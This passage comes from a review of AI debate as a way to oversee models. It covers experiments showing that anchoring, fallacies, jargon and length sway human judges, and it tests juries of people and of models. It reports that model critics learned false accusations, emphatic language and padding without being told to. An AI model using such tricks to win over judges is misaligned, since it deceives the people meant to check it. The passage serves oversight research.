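In four of the debates, neither side used any special technique. In the other 64, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring, which relies on the weight people give to whatever they learn first; logical fallacies; professional-sounding jargon; or longer arguments. The honest side used the technique as often as the dishonest side, so the researchers could measure whether it attracted votes regardless of who was right. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

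The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. About 67% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect when the first speaker used a technique, compared with about 50% when the second speaker used one. The shift is half the difference between these figures.

Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer arguments. None was statistically significant, because fewer people saw each one. Longer arguments, the technique that DeepMind's critic discovered when it had no word limit, had the largest estimate, but the study found no reliable difference between the four techniques.

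The design probably overstates how powerful such rhetoric usually is. The researchers kept a debate only if the technique changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and of none in the opposite direction. They also reused the opponent's speeches from the ordinary version, so the opponent never objected to the technique.

A real opponent could have pointed out a fallacy, which might have helped. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, though some of the 88 may have suspected that side because they already disagreed with it. The study also had no condition with a single advocate, so it shows that people can be swayed in a debate, but not whether a consultant would have swayed them more.

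Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Since each story had a fixed speaking order, differences between the four stories could explain part of this gap. If the effect is real, it is the opposite of the advantage Wells and colleagues attribute to having the last word. The two figures average 52%, so these judges were barely better than guessing. Of the participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the rest.

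Liu and colleagues told the debaters which techniques to use, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would learn them through training. But this is plausible, because the critics in the experiments with model judges learned to use emphatic language, false accusations and sheer length without being told to.

### Juries

If a debater can exploit one judge's weakness, judges with different weaknesses might outvote that judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued for such diverse juries in 2026. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that paper, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce this risk.

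As with any majority vote, a jury helps only if the jurors' errors differ and each juror is usually right. If a trick fools each of three independent jurors 60% of the time, it fools a majority of them 64.8% of the time, so the jury does worse against that trick than a single judge would.

Voting worked well among people. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the individual judgments from their experiments into juries, majority verdicts rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more confident jurors more weight produced figures of 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements are statistically significant. In a separate condition, people who had read the debate discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

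For model juries, composition mattered more than size. The accuracy of juries made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1% when they discussed the debate, but the change was not significant. Juries of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Requiring three copies of Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Expanding juries from three members to seven didn't significantly improve any method.

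Conformity explains much of this. In the juries of seven copies, members in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while members in a wrong minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In the diverse juries, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the right answer.

We can't yet credit the mixture of models for this, because the diverse jurors also had different demographic personas in their prompts and the experiment didn't separate the two. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting with diverse model juries, the arrangement closest to the calculation above, and the debaters hadn't been trained to win over a jury. A trained debater would look for arguments that fool most of the jurors at once, and such arguments would be easier to find if the jurors shared many of their mistakes.
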